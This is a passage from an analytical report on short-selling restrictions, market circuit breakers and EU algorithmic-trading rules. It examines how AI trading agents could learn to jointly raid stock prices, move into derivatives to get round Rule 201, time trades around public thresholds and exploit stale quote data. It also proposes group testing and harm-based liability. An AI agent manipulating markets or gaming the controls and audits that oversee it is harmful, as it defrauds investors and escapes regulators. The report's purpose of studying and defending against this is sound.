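Some participants in the SEC's meetings doubted that brokers' duty to seek good prices for customers could replace the trade-through rule, according to WilmerHale's *The SEC Takes Aim at the Trade-Through Rule* (2026). If investors post fewer bids because others can trade past them, each short sale would also move the price further. Comments on the proposal were due by 17 August. In October, Lyudvig reported in *SEC Eyes Sweeping Market Reforms* (2026) that proposed changes to Regulation NMS could come in early 2027.

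### Whether a learning agent would move

An agent rewarded only for profit has no reason to stay in one market if it can earn more in another. In the first section's joint raid, a rule added $30,000 to each agent's costs, or 60 cents for each of its 50,000 shares. If an agent can get the same exposure through puts for less than 60 cents a share in extra costs, it earns more by switching. The gap between the buying and selling price is often a few cents on a large company's options, but it can easily exceed 60 cents on a small company's.

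An agent can move only to markets its designer has connected it to. The agent that Tsaknaki and colleagues trained could trade only one asset, so it could not have learned to use options. A Q-learning agent with access to several markets would have to try each one many times and lose money on its mistakes. A language model's training text covers puts and swaps, so an agent built on one could try them on the first day. Robinhood already lets customers' agents trade options, so some of these agents already have access to them.

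Agents that coordinate tacitly, with the share price as their only signal, can continue to do so after one of them switches to derivatives. If that agent buys puts instead of selling short and the dealer hedges by selling the share, the others still see the price fall. If it moves to an offshore perpetual contract and nobody hedges in the share market, its trades don't affect the share price, so the others get no signal and the joint raid may fail.

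Options on large companies are probably the easiest way around the restrictions, because trading costs are low and the dealer sells the shares as a hedge. Tokenized venues are too small for now, and sellers of perpetual futures have to make payments when the contract has fallen further than the share. Night trading ranks between these options. It has been cheap since the November order, but few traders are active who might follow the manipulators' selling. None of the trading simulations described earlier let agents choose between a share and a contract on it, so nobody has measured how quickly they would switch.

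## Trading at machine speed and around a known threshold

The uptick rule made short sellers wait for a price change, with no minimum time. A short seller could sell again as soon as a buyer would pay a legal price, whether that took an hour or a millisecond. How much the rule slows a raid therefore depends on how fast the market moves.

### How long a legal sale takes to arrive

Suppose a raider wants to short 100,000 shares, and each time she can legally sell short, she sells 400 shares, the number at the best bid in the first section's order book. She needs 250 chances to sell. That takes more than four hours if a chance comes once a minute, but only 25 seconds if chances come ten times a second.

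| Time between chances | Basis | Chances an hour | Time to short 100,000 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 222 seconds | Measured average, 2011–2013 | 16 | 15 hours 25 minutes |
| 1 minute | Illustration | 60 | 4 hours 10 minutes |
| 58 seconds | Measured median, 2011–2013 | 62 | 4 hours 2 minutes |
| 0.1 second | Illustration | 36,000 | 25 seconds |

Barardehi and colleagues measured the waits for an uptick in shares near the 10% line. These waits only roughly indicate how often the uptick rule would have allowed a sale, and the average probably includes many thinly traded shares. Still, the waits are much closer to the slow illustration than to the fast one.

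A share can go a minute without an uptick, even though exchanges handle orders very quickly. When an uptick comes, dozens of programs may compete for it within a few microseconds. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* describes a study of London Stock Exchange messages, which found that traders often race each other to the same order and that the races last microseconds. The US exchange IEX delays all incoming orders by 350 microseconds to blunt such races. In a race for an uptick, the fastest program would take most of the chances, so a slower short seller would wait longer than the table suggests.

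In a very busy share, the wait may be short enough for a raid to finish in seconds. Buyers' programs would still get 250 chances to respond, as many as if the raid took four hours, but human owners would not. An owner who needs ten minutes to find out why the price is falling would have ample time during a four-hour raid, but one that took seconds would be over before they knew the reason.

The uptick rule would restrain short sellers more in a slower market. Until 2020, Taiwan's stock exchange matched orders in batches, and between 2010 and 2014 it shortened the interval between batches from 25 seconds to five. A price that forms every 25 seconds can change at most 144 times an hour, compared with 720 times at five-second intervals. If half the changes were rises, a short seller would get at most 72 upticks an hour at the longer interval and 360 at the shorter one. But slowing the whole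 market has drawbacks. When Taiwan switched to continuous trading, shares in small and medium-sized companies became easier to trade and their prices more accurate.

### From an eighth of a dollar to half a cent

Smaller ticks have also weakened the restriction. In the hypothetical market where every 1,000 shares move the price by one cent, a one-cent uptick takes 1,000 shares of buying, while an uptick of an eighth of a dollar, the usual tick in 1938, takes 12,500. The one-cent uptick also reverses only a hundredth of a one-dollar fall, compared with an eighth for the older tick.

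Karl Diether, one of the economists who studied the SEC's 2005 trial, thought that fast trading, decimal prices and the many routes into the market had made the uptick rule little more than a nuisance. In the Tuck School of Business' *The Uptick Rule and a Long View of Short Selling* (2009), Diether added that it might be "difficult to even determine the last tick in a useful way". The trial did not disproportionately increase the volatility of five-minute price falls, which is reassuring about slow raids, but a raid that took 25 seconds and then reversed could fit inside one five-minute period and hardly affect the return.

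The tick may shrink again, because on 18 September 2024 the SEC adopted a half-cent tick for certain shares priced at $1 or more, chosen by their average spread. The SEC estimated that almost 1,800 stocks would qualify, accounting for about 66% of the shares traded, according to *Reg NMS resized* by the law firm Davis Polk.

The half-cent tick has not taken effect. Opponents challenged it in court, and the SEC suspended it that December. A federal appeals court rejected the challenge in October 2025, but the SEC then delayed compliance until November 2026. *Order Granting Temporary Exemptive Relief* (2026), issued by the SEC on 11 June, moved the date to the first business day of November 2027. Exchanges and brokers had complained that they were already rebuilding their systems for other changes, including trading 23 hours a day. The new date is also uncertain because the SEC has said it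 will rewrite the tick size, according to Gayed's October investor newsletter, *The SEC Wants to Drop the Rule Behind 17 Stock Exchanges* (2026).

A half-cent tick would also loosen Rule 201. With a best bid of $45.00, a restricted short seller could display an offer at $45.005 instead of $45.01. More buyers would probably accept the smaller premium, so she would wait less time to sell. The effect should be small, since some venues can already match hidden orders at half-cent prices.

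### Which best bid counts

Rule 201 refers to the "current" national best bid, but updates to that bid reach different venues at different times. By the time a venue has looked up the best bid and executed an order, the bid may have changed several times. The SEC called this "flickering" in its 2010 release.

Several firms wanted the SEC to name one official source for the best bid, such as the central processors' feed, so that every venue would treat orders alike. Others replied that quotes flicker even on a single feed and reach traders at different times, and one warned that the feed's failure could disrupt the whole market. The SEC declined to require a single feed. Each venue must track the best bid in real time, monitor delays in its data and take reasonable steps to deal with them. A venue may also keep a "snapshot", a record of the best bid it saw when it executed or displayed an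 order.

In practice, the bid that counts is usually the one the venue could see. Two venues with reasonable procedures can treat the same order differently at the same moment, and their snapshots can show that both followed their procedures.

Data delays also affect the broker's own price check. Suppose the best bid is $45.00 and a buyer posts a new bid of $45.01. A broker with fast data sees the new bid and, under this check, can mark an order "short exempt" only if it is priced above $45.01. A broker whose data arrive three milliseconds later still sees $45.00, so it can mark an order at $45.01 "short exempt" and sell to the new bid. One brokerage objected that the provision would penalise firms with the best data systems.

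Brokers have to monitor and correct delays in their data, so a broker that knowingly used slow data would break the rule. But an agent that chose between brokers only by profit might come to favour the one with slower data without any record of why.

Programs can also use a brief dip in the bid. If the best bid drops from $45.00 to $44.95 and recovers five milliseconds later, a program can display an offer at $44.96 before it recovers. The offer was legal when it appeared, so a returning buyer can still trade with it. No person could react that quickly. Agents that cancel their own bids, as in the example two sections ago, could create the dip deliberately.

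In 2010 the SEC expected snapshots to cost firms little, because most had probably already built the necessary systems to comply with the trade-through rule. According to Gayed, a senior SEC official expects the trade-through rule to end in the first quarter of 2027. If it does, venues would still have to track the best bid for Rule 201, but they would have one less reason to do it well.

### The fall of 6 May 2010

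The flash crash shows how quickly a market can fall compared with how quickly Rule 201 could take effect. Venues did not yet have to comply with the rule, so we can only infer what effect it might have had.

On May 6, 2010, share prices were already falling on news about European government debt when a large investor began to hedge its shares by selling 75,000 futures on the S&P 500 index. WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash* describes the program it used, which sold at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. This pace limit had the same weakness as the uptick rule. If 10,000 contracts trade in one minute, such a program sells 900 in the next. If panic raises the volume to 50,000, it sells 4,500, even though the extra trading may not mean more willing buyers.

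From 2:41 to 2:44 p.m., the futures and a large fund that tracks the same index each fell by about 3%, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. The worst of the index's fall came between 2:45 and 2:46. The main indexes, already more than 4% below the previous close, dropped a further 5% to 6% within minutes, according to MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010).

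A share that matched these figures would have reached a low 9% to 10% below its previous close, so one of the sharpest falls in the market's history might not have triggered Rule 201 in a typical share. If it had, the restriction would have begun at about the time prices started to recover.

The rule would have mattered more for shares that fell further than the market. Within two weeks, the staffs of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reported in *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* that about 14% of securities had fallen at least 10% below their 2:40 price, and some had traded at one cent. Market makers had met their duty to keep quoting by posting "stub quotes", bids so low that nobody expected them to trade. When the real bids ran out, these were the best bids left, so some shares sold for one cent.

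Short sales made up about 70% of the cancelled trades against stub quotes that the staffs examined from 2:45 to 2:50, and about 90% over the next five minutes. Once in force for a share, Rule 201 would have barred short sales to a one-cent bid, but the same sellers could still have offered the share at two cents, and owners could still have sold at one cent. The figures don't show that the short sellers were trying to push prices down, since a seller who sends an order to trade at any price may not know that the bids have disappeared.

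Late data would have distorted the price test. ForexLive's *CFTC SEC panel issues report on May 6 flash crash* (2010) says that for more than five minutes from 2:44, the New York exchange's quotes in 1,665 securities reached the public feed with delays of 5 to 20 seconds or more. If a $50 share is falling by 1% a minute, a bid that is 20 seconds old is about 17 cents too high. A venue relying on the public feed would then have made short sellers ask at least 17 cents above the real bid.

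This delay would have made the restriction stricter than intended during the fall. It would have mattered much less in the rebound, because the national best bid is the highest bid on any exchange, and current bids elsewhere would have exceeded New York's outdated low ones.

The futures exchange acted much faster. At 2:45:28 its system paused trading in the S&P 500 futures for five seconds, because the next trades would have set off a chain of automatic sell orders. The price rebounded afterwards, though the pause may not have caused the rebound. The exchange's trigger responded to the orders waiting in the market, whereas Rule 201 takes effect only after the price falls to a set level.

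### Why prices might speed up near a threshold

Traders also know Rule 201's trigger price in advance. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) uses a model of market-wide trading halts to study how a known trigger can affect prices before they reach it. These halts stop trading in all US shares. The first begins when the S&P 500 falls 7% below its previous close and lasts 15 minutes.

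In the model, investors fear being stuck with shares they cannot sell during a halt, and this fear grows as the market nears the trigger. Some sell early, and the price has to drop further to attract buyers. The drop makes a halt more likely, which brings out more sellers. This is called the magnet effect. Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* reports that the researchers also studied S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 and found that volatility, trading volume and the likelihood of sharp falls all rose as the trigger got closer. China's experience in January 2016 also fits the model, as a new 5% trigger halted the market on two of its first four days and the authorities soon abolished it.

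Other evidence is mixed. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers* looked at a small group of stocks approaching an upper price limit during a market collapse. By one measure, their pull towards the limit was six times as strong when the market index was within 3% of a halt. But *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that trading volume dropped and the market became more stable in the crucial phase of most of the circuit-breaker events it studied.

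The theory doesn't fully apply to Rule 201, because the rule never stops owners from selling. Once the restriction begins, owners face little competition for the existing bids, so they have less reason to rush. Traders who expect to need to sell short, such as dealers who have sold puts, are the ones with a reason to hurry.

Suppose a share closed at $50.00 and has fallen to $45.50, and that every 1,000 shares sold lower the price by one cent. Five dealers each expect to short 10,000 shares as a hedge if the price reaches $45.00, the level that triggers the restriction. To avoid hedging under the restriction, each shorts the shares now. Together they sell 50,000 shares, which lowers the price to $45.00 and triggers the restriction.

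Such rushes were probably uncommon from 2011 to 2013, when Barardehi and colleagues found no bunching of shares at the 10% line.

### How large traders in Shenzhen used a price limit

People have traded around a public threshold in China, where a share generally cannot rise or fall by more than 10% in a day. In *Daily Price Limits and Destructive Market Behavior*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2017) used account records from the Shenzhen Stock Exchange for 2012 to 2015. Shares there closed at the upper limit 21,005 times in those years and at the lower limit 13,569 times.

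Suppose good news makes a $50 share worth $54. Speculators buy until it closes at the $55 limit. Other investors cannot tell how much higher the price would have gone, and many assume that the limit cut the rise short. The next morning, the speculators sell to them at $56. The price later falls to $54.

The records fit this account. Investors with more than 10 million yuan in shares tended to buy on the day a share hit the upper limit and sell the next day, while small and medium-sized investors did the opposite. Prices kept rising the day after a share closed at the limit, but not the day after a rise of slightly less than 10%. The gain reversed in the long run, and by more when the large investors had bought more.

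There is strong evidence that the threshold itself attracted the strategy. To test whether large investors were simply exploiting people who chase rising prices, whatever the limit, the researchers followed 119 troubled companies whose limit tightened from 10% to 5%. Investors could usually tell from a company's poor results, months in advance, that the tighter limit was coming. During those months, large investors did not respond to a rise of more than 5% by buying and then selling the next day. Once the 5% limit applied, they did so when a stock hit it, and rises of more than 4% became much more common.

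Chen, Gao and colleagues argue that the speculators did not need to conspire because a large, visible price rise during the day was enough to coordinate their trading. They call the price limit a "coordination device". They could not separate this effect from the naivety of other investors or the publicity a share gets when it hits the limit.

They expected no matching strategy at the lower limit, because short selling in China was difficult and costly. Short selling is much easier in the United States, but a share that triggers Rule 201 can keep falling, so the trigger does not suggest that a further price move is being held back. A US raider would therefore lack the false signal that persuaded investors in Shenzhen to buy.

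### The 10% line as a signal between agents

Learning agents might use the 10% line in the same way. This is conjecture, because no simulation described so far put learning agents under a short-sale rule with a public threshold, but it is a reasonable guess, since Yang's agents sometimes learned to time their attacks by meaningless random numbers. An agent trading under Rule 201 would probably also have the necessary information, because it can't price its short sales correctly without knowing whether the restriction applies.

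Agents might learn to sell a share short together as its price approaches the trigger, while they can still sell at the bid. An agent that did this at random would earn more whenever others happened to do the same. Over many price falls, the agents could learn to treat the distance to the trigger as a cue to sell.

The agents might also use the trigger as a cue to stop selling and all buy back at once. The price alone doesn't clearly show when followers have finished selling, but every trader can see on the public feed when a restriction starts.

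However, a known end point can undo a joint plan. If two agents expect to buy back shares when the price has fallen 10%, each can earn more by buying back at 9.9%. If each learns that the other buys back at 9.9%, it does better to buy back at 9.8%, and so on. Agents that punish early exits, as some did in the simulations, might avoid this.

Researchers could test the idea by training agents with a 10% trigger and then again with a 12% one. If the joint selling moved with the trigger, the agents would be using the trigger as a signal. If it didn't, they would be responding to something else, such as the point at which followers start to sell. The change in limits in Shenzhen provided essentially the same test for investors.

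### Whether a slow rule still gives people time

A defender of Rule 201 could reply that it does not need to match the speed of machines. The SEC wanted the restriction to give traders "an opportunity to re-evaluate circumstances", and it lasts until the end of the next trading day however fast the market moves, so shareholders have overnight to consider the news. The restriction also applies simultaneously on ordinary trading venues across the country. By contrast, on 6 May 2010 the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in some shares on its own, and critics argued that orders went to other venues with fewer buyers. Others thought the slower trading had helped buyers return.

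This is a good reply for raids that last days, such as the one alleged at Citigroup, provided the price falls far enough in a day. It is also fairly good for raids that depend on frightening owners into selling. If owners take an hour to panic, the raider has to keep its short position open for that hour, however fast it sold at the start, and bargain hunters have time to buy.

The reply fails when the followers trade automatically. Orders that sell at a set price can all trigger in the first few seconds, before the price has fallen 10% and before any owner has noticed. The five-second pause in the futures market addressed this danger, but neither Rule 201 nor the uptick rule does. As more investors let agents trade for them, more of the panic selling could happen at that speed.

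## Controls that act on orders, positions and operators

The five-second pause in the futures market on 6 May 2010 applied to every order. Several other controls also apply whether or not a seller owns the shares, so they can cover raids that the price tests miss. They limit how fast a price can fall, how much one customer can sell, how many orders a program can send, or how often the market trades.

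The joint raid from the first section can be used to test these controls. Two agents with different owners each short 50,000 shares of a $50 stock. When the price reaches $49.00, followers sell 150,000 shares and push it down to $47.50. The two agents make $150,000 between them, while an agent that raids alone only breaks even.

| Control | What it responds to | The agents' joint profit |
|---|---|---|
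| Rule 201 | A 10% fall from the previous close | $150,000 |
| Limit up-limit down, 5% band | A 5% fall from the average of the last five minutes | $150,000, or nothing if the followers buy back after a pause |
| Broker's limit of $1 million per customer | The size of each customer's position | Nothing |
| Cap of one order a second | The number of orders | $150,000 |
| Batch auctions | Nothing in particular, since they change all trading | $50,000 to $140,000 or more |
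| Joint limit of 60,000 shares | The agents' combined position | Nothing |

### Pausing trading in one share

US exchanges introduced limit up-limit down in 2013, in response to the flash crash. The system prevents trades outside a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. The band is usually 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others. If the best offer drops to the bottom of the band and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in the share stops everywhere for five minutes.

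In a fast raid on a large company, the followers' last sales only just reach the bottom of the band, at $47.50. The agents then buy, which lifts the price off the bottom before a pause can begin. If the followers had wanted to sell 200,000 shares, the last 50,000 would have waited unsold at $47.50, and the agents could have bought them there without pushing the price up. The agents would then have made $187,500, compared with $200,000 without the band.

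Agents that don't buy back their shares before a pause are in danger, because they stay short for five minutes while shareholders look for bad news and find none. If the followers buy back their 150,000 shares when trading resumes, the raid earns nothing.

The band mainly catches sudden falls. The average lags a steadily falling price by about two and a half minutes, so the price has to drop by roughly 2% a minute to reach a 5% band. A raid that lowers the price by 5% over ten minutes is too slow to reach the band, and the fall is too small to trigger Rule 201.

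Unlike the price tests, the bands still apply when agents sell shares they own. But a trading pause also shuts out buyers who might have ended the panic and dealers who need to hedge. The bands operate only during regular hours, so they don't protect against an overnight raid.

### Brokers' limits and the kill switch

A broker can block an order before it reaches the market. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) introduced Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange or give customers access to one. The rule, codified at *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires the broker to set a credit or capital limit for each customer and reject orders that would exceed it. The broker must also reject orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size, or because they repeat an earlier order. The broker's chief executive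 must certify the controls every year.

A $1 million limit would hold each agent to 20,000 shares. Together the agents would lower the price by only 40 cents, and the followers would not sell. But the limit is meant to protect the broker from financial exposure, so a rich customer can expect a high one. A fund with $100 million could short many times 50,000 shares of this stock. A poorer customer could open accounts at three brokers and get a separate limit at each.

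The EU's rules for investment firms that trade by algorithm are more detailed. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 19.7.2016* (2016), known as RTS 6, requires caps on the size and value of each order and on the number of messages. It also requires a throttle that disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions, until a staff member turns it back on. If a firm set that number at ten, the throttle could interrupt the 18 equal sales in the example based on the market of Tsaknaki and colleagues. It would also interrupt an ordinary program selling a pension fund's shares in equal slices, so firms have good reason to set the number high.

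RTS 6 also requires a kill switch, which lets a firm cancel all its unfilled orders at once. This does little against a raid, because the agents' short-sale orders usually fill immediately, leaving few to cancel. Cancelling orders also leaves the short positions open, so someone at the firm must decide when to buy back. If they wait until the followers have sold, the firm earns as much as it would have if the agent had timed the purchase.

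Speed is a problem for human supervisors too. RTS 6 requires alerts about disorderly trading to appear within five seconds. In five seconds, a group selling 400 shares ten times a second would sell 20,000, before anyone had read the alert.

### Fewer orders, or trading at intervals

An agent capped at one order a second, with 400 shares in each order, would need 250 seconds to short 100,000 shares. Two agents with different owners would need 125 seconds, because each has its own cap. Larger orders would make the cap almost irrelevant, so it works only alongside a limit on order size.

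A cap on messages would also not stop the agents from cancelling bids to lower the best bid, since they needed only two cancellations in the earlier example. It would hurt market makers more, because they constantly change their quotes in hundreds of stocks. A market maker that had used up its allowance could not cancel an outdated bid while the price was falling. To limit that risk, it would probably bid for fewer shares or at lower prices, so each of the raiders' sales would move the price further.

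Batch auctions slow all traders equally. In 2015 the economists Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed that exchanges replace continuous trading with auctions held at regular intervals, such as every tenth of a second. Orders that arrive between auctions stay hidden until the next one. The exchange then finds the price at which supply meets demand, and all trades happen at that price.

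The proposal was a response to the race for speed, not to manipulation. Budish, Cramton and Shim found that as technology got faster, the median duration of price gaps between S&P 500 futures and a fund tracking the same index fell from 97 milliseconds in 2005 to 7 in 2011, but the profit from each gap barely changed. In slides on algorithmic trading, Wellman (2016), a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, makes a similar case for periodic trading, noting that in a continuous market any difference in speed matters, however small.

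A single price per auction would reduce the profit of a raider who traded quickly. If the two agents sold all 100,000 shares in one auction, they would receive the final price of $49.00 for every share instead of an average of $49.50. If they also bought the shares back in one auction, they would pay $48.50 a share. Their profit would be $50,000, a third of what they would make in continuous trading.

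They could recover most of the difference by spreading each stage over ten auctions, for a profit of $140,000. At ten auctions a second, this would add about two seconds to the raid. Holding auctions five minutes apart would add more than an hour and a half, but few investors would be willing to wait up to five minutes for an ordinary trade.

Batch auctions also might not stop agents from learning to coordinate. In Dou and colleagues' simulations, agents traded in rounds, with one price for all orders in a round, and still learned to collude. Hiding orders between auctions would not have hindered them, because they relied on past prices. Auctions might even make a joint raid more stable, because an agent can no longer gain by buying back a millisecond before its partner, though it can still gain by buying back one auction earlier.

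### One owner or several

If one firm runs both agents, it can add up their positions and limit the total without knowing whether they are coordinating. RTS 6 already requires firms to be able to calculate their total exposure, and that of each trader and client, in real time. A joint limit of 60,000 shares would stop the agents' selling at $49.40, before the price fell far enough for followers to join in.

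If the agents have separate owners, no single owner holds their combined position. A broker that served both agents could see it, and Rule 15c3-5 requires a limit on the broker's own total as well as on each customer's. But a limit that protects the broker may still allow a position large enough for a raid, and agents with different brokers would not fall under the same limit. Even common ownership can be hard to detect. When a client with direct market access passes that access on to its own clients, RTS 6 requires the firm providing the access to distinguish those clients' orders, but not to know who the clients are.

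US futures law offers a partial model. For position limits, it treats traders who act under an express or implied agreement or understanding as one person. It is an open legal question whether two programs that learned to respond to the same prices have an implied understanding. Someone would also have to detect the programs' behavior before the rule could be enforced.

Capping everyone's combined short sales in a share at, say, 60,000 an hour would stop the raid without requiring the regulator to identify the group. But the fastest traders, possibly the raiders, would use most of the quota, and once it ran out, market makers and hedgers couldn't sell short either.

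Separately owned agents may also behave alike without learning from each other. In *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, Danielsson and Uthemann (2024) model traders who must decide whether to stay or run, for example by selling. When traders rely heavily on the same public signal, it can lead them all to run at once. Danielsson and Uthemann expect AI systems to behave this way because the systems share data, methods and designs.

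Speed makes a run more likely still. In their model, a crisis occurs if the proportion of traders who run exceeds the strength of the system, θ. The critical strength is

θ* = (c/b) · [(1 − μ)p + μ]

where c is the cost of staying, b is the payoff from staying if no crisis occurs (before that cost), μ is the proportion of AI traders, and p is the chance that a human who tries to run succeeds. AI traders always succeed. If c/b is 0.5 and p is 0.6, a market of humans is vulnerable when its strength is below 0.3. With only AI traders, the figure rises to 0.5.

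Similar agents that trade together could also serve as followers in a raid. Limiting the raiders' positions would make these agents harder to trigger, but it would not make them less similar.

### What trade records would show

After the flash crash, the SEC ordered exchanges and brokers to build the consolidated audit trail, which links orders, cancellations and trades across US markets to the accounts behind them. With such records, which the Citigroup study lacked, an investigator could see that two agents had sold in the same minute and bought back in the same minute on 40 days.

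But matching trades can have other causes. Wellman's slides describe a study that counted 18,520 extreme price moves over five years, each too fast for people to react to. The study attributed them to programs interacting with each other. Other researchers proposed a simpler explanation, a type of order that can ignore better prices on other exchanges.

The audit trail also has a gap that matters more for agents than for people. Ren and colleagues observe that the trail shows what an agent ordered but no longer shows why. To explain an order, an investigator would need the data the agent received, the contents of its memory, the version of the model and a way to rerun the decision on the same inputs. Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct even one decision.

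Working out which agent caused an outcome is harder still. Ren and colleagues cite a test on failed runs by teams of AI agents, in which the best method identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the decisive step only 14.2%. Those agents belonged to a single system, and an investigator looking into two rival firms would probably start with less information.

If firms kept working copies of their agents, a regulator could replay a suspicious day and force one agent to buy back early, much as Tran and Yu did in their simulated markets. If the other agent then behaved differently, that would be good evidence that it was responding to its partner and not just to the news. Danielsson and Uthemann want authorities to build their own AI systems and connect them directly to firms' systems. A regulator might use such a link to find out how an agent would respond to a price fall before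 one happened.

### Intent and agreement

Even perfect records might not be enough to win a case in the United States. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act, a central anti-fraud provision, requires proof of intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, although many courts accept recklessness. Ropes & Gray's *Enforcement Attorneys Analyze AI's Impact on Financial Markets and Trading Regulation* (2026) describes how hard it is to prove intent when an algorithm develops a manipulative pattern on its own.

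The raiders would have another defence, because they made only real trades at market prices and told no lies. *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation*, by Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, describes federal courts as sharply split over whether trading alone can ever be illegal manipulation.

Collusion law depends on agreement. The Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Firms do not break it by watching each other's prices and responding in parallel. Goldstein explains that regulators have looked for explicit communication or intent because people were thought to struggle to sustain collusion without it. Learning agents undermine that assumption, so Goldstein thinks the approach may need to change, and sees an even stronger case for change with coordinated manipulation than with agents that trade less. Goldstein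 does not propose a specific replacement.

Prosecutors may still be able to prove the operator's intent. If a firm's surveillance flags the same pattern on ten days and the firm keeps the agent running, it will have a hard time claiming that an eleventh raid was an accident. But firms may then avoid monitoring their agents, so this approach works only if they also have a duty to monitor them.

The alternative is to define manipulation by its effects. EU law already does this to some extent, since regulators can impose administrative penalties, without proving intent, for trades that give misleading signals about a price. Azzutti (2024), in the doctoral dissertation *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, nevertheless finds significant gaps and proposes a definition centred on harm, layers of administrative and criminal liability, supervision based on how traders behave, and EU-wide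 surveillance that covers several markets at once.

Simulations show how harm might be measured. *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark* (Shearer and Rauterberg, 2022) studies a trader who could profit by moving a benchmark, a reference price used to settle other contracts. Some of the manipulative strategies came from deep reinforcement learning. The manipulator did worse in the market but gained much more from the benchmark. When both market and benchmark profits were counted, the traders in the market were better off as a group. The likely losers were outsiders who had bet the other way on the benchmark. SEBI alleges that Jane Street followed a similar pattern in India, doing worse in the market but gaining more from options.

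These results support an effects-based approach, because the harm is the same whether a person planned the strategy or a program learned it. They also show that a regulator could miss the main victims by counting only losses in the market where the trades took place.

Measuring harm is much harder in a live market. Traders who follow a raider sell too cheaply, while those who follow a well-informed short seller avoid a larger loss, and it may take months to tell which happened. A rule based on harm could therefore punish honest short sellers whose information was slow to prove correct.

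### The case for existing duties

A regulator that can penalise the operator for poor controls may not need to prove manipulation. Brokers already have to supervise the trading they let through. FINRA's *Market Access Rule*, guidance from the US brokers' self-regulatory body, describes reviews for potentially manipulative patterns and regular tests of brokers' controls. In the EU, RTS 6 requires a firm to monitor its own and its clients' trading for signs of manipulation, and the firm remains fully responsible when it buys its software from a vendor.

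The EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), issued a non-binding briefing in February on how national authorities should supervise algorithmic trading, including the use of AI. RTS 6 does not mention AI, but ESMA expects firms to consider AI's influence in their annual self-assessments, according to Macfarlanes' *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*.

Tom Lin, a law professor at Temple University, also favours using existing powers. According to The Regulatory Review's *AI and the Future of Market Manipulation*, Lin wants the SEC and the Justice Department to seek heavier penalties for AI-related misconduct, with leniency for firms that tried to prevent it. A firm's score would rise with aggravating factors and fall with a strong compliance programme. Critics of this approach say firms cannot know in advance what the law requires, and Lin accepts that clear public guidance should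 accompany the approach.

The case for existing duties is persuasive when one agent raids alone or one firm runs the whole group, but weak when the agents have different owners. In the joint raid, both firms might have excellent controls, and each could truthfully say that its agent's trades would have earned nothing on their own.

Penalties also affect people and programs differently. Suppose regulators catch one raid in 50 and fine each firm $5 million. The expected fine is $100,000 per raid, more than the $75,000 each agent makes, so a sensible manager would stop. An agent whose training included no fines would continue. Danielsson and Uthemann argue more generally that rewards and punishments lose their effect on a system that pursues only its programmed objective. The designer has to build the fine into the agent's reward or prevent the raid in some other way.

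### Testing agents together

RTS 6 requires a firm to test its trading algorithms before use, in an environment separate from live trading, to check that they do not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly markets. A firm that tested one of the two raiders alone would see it lower the price slightly and break even. The annual stress test, which doubles the highest trading and message volumes of the past six months, checks whether the systems can handle the load and would not show what the agents might learn to do together. Goldstein argues that studying each algorithm in isolation is insufficient because each one learns from an environment that includes the others.

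A group test could place agents from several firms in one simulated market, along with investors who follow price trends. The testers would let the agents keep learning, compare the profits they make together with those they make alone, and then force one agent to abandon a joint strategy. An exchange could host the test so that rival firms would not have to show each other their code. RTS 6 already allows firms to use a trading venue's test environment.

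Fifty agents can form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 groups of three, so testers could start with agents that share a model or trade the same small companies' shares. However, they might miss an unexpected combination.

Agents that keep learning after the test are a bigger problem. According to *MiFID II*, a summary by the law firm Linklaters, the ESMA briefing lists material changes after which firms should consider retesting. RTS 6 also requires firms to record who made and approved each material change to their software. These rules poorly suit an agent that adjusts itself after every trade. A firm could freeze the agent while it trades and release what it has learned in tested updates, but the agent would then adapt more slowly.

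RTS 6 also exempts an algorithm from most of its testing requirements if it only decides what to trade and people place the orders. Two such algorithms could still learn to recommend a joint raid, and each person placing the orders might see only a sensible short sale.

### Rules for types of agent

Aldridge, Belleau-Bhowmik and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in Automated Markets*, propose fitting rules to the way agents behave instead of setting uniform limits on volatility or turnover. They trained three types of agent on hourly prices for three cryptocurrencies. All were rewarded for risk-adjusted returns, with some additions:

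- A "rational arbitrageur" paid extra penalties for volatility and frequent trading.
- A "manipulator" earned a bonus for frequent trading and cared mainly about short-term gains.
- A "retail herd-follower" earned a bonus for following recent price trends.

Periods of heavy losses were most frequent but short among the herd-followers, and least frequent but longest among the manipulators. The active rational agents had the most volatile returns, but not the longest periods of loss. Aldridge and colleagues therefore suggest trading pauses and limits on borrowing for herding, and closer surveillance and possibly cancellation fees for manipulators. They advise against using volatility alone to trigger regulation.

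The experiment cannot show that these rules would work. Each agent trained separately and could neither move the price nor sell short. The losses therefore measure how the strategies performed, not how they affected the market. The pilot used one training run per configuration, and in two cases the rational agent learned not to trade. Aldridge and colleagues present the results as a reason for further tests.

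The categories may also miss the agents that matter most here. The manipulator's defining feature is its bonus for frequent trading, but the raid based on Tsaknaki and colleagues' market takes only 21 trades, and a raider that sells once and buys once makes only two. Agents in other simulations learned to manipulate prices when rewarded only for profit. A regulator who sorted agents by their stated objectives would probably classify these agents as rational traders.

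### How far the controls have been tested

Use in real markets is some evidence that a control is workable, but not that it stops learned coordination.

| Control or proposal | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Trading pauses, brokers' limits and message caps | In use, but absent from the simulations of coordinating agents described earlier |
| Batch auctions | Theory and market data on the race for speed; agents have learned to collude in simulations that trade in rounds |
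| Joint limits on separately owned agents | Argument only |
| Liability based on harm | Legal argument, plus simulations that measure the harm from a benchmark manipulator |
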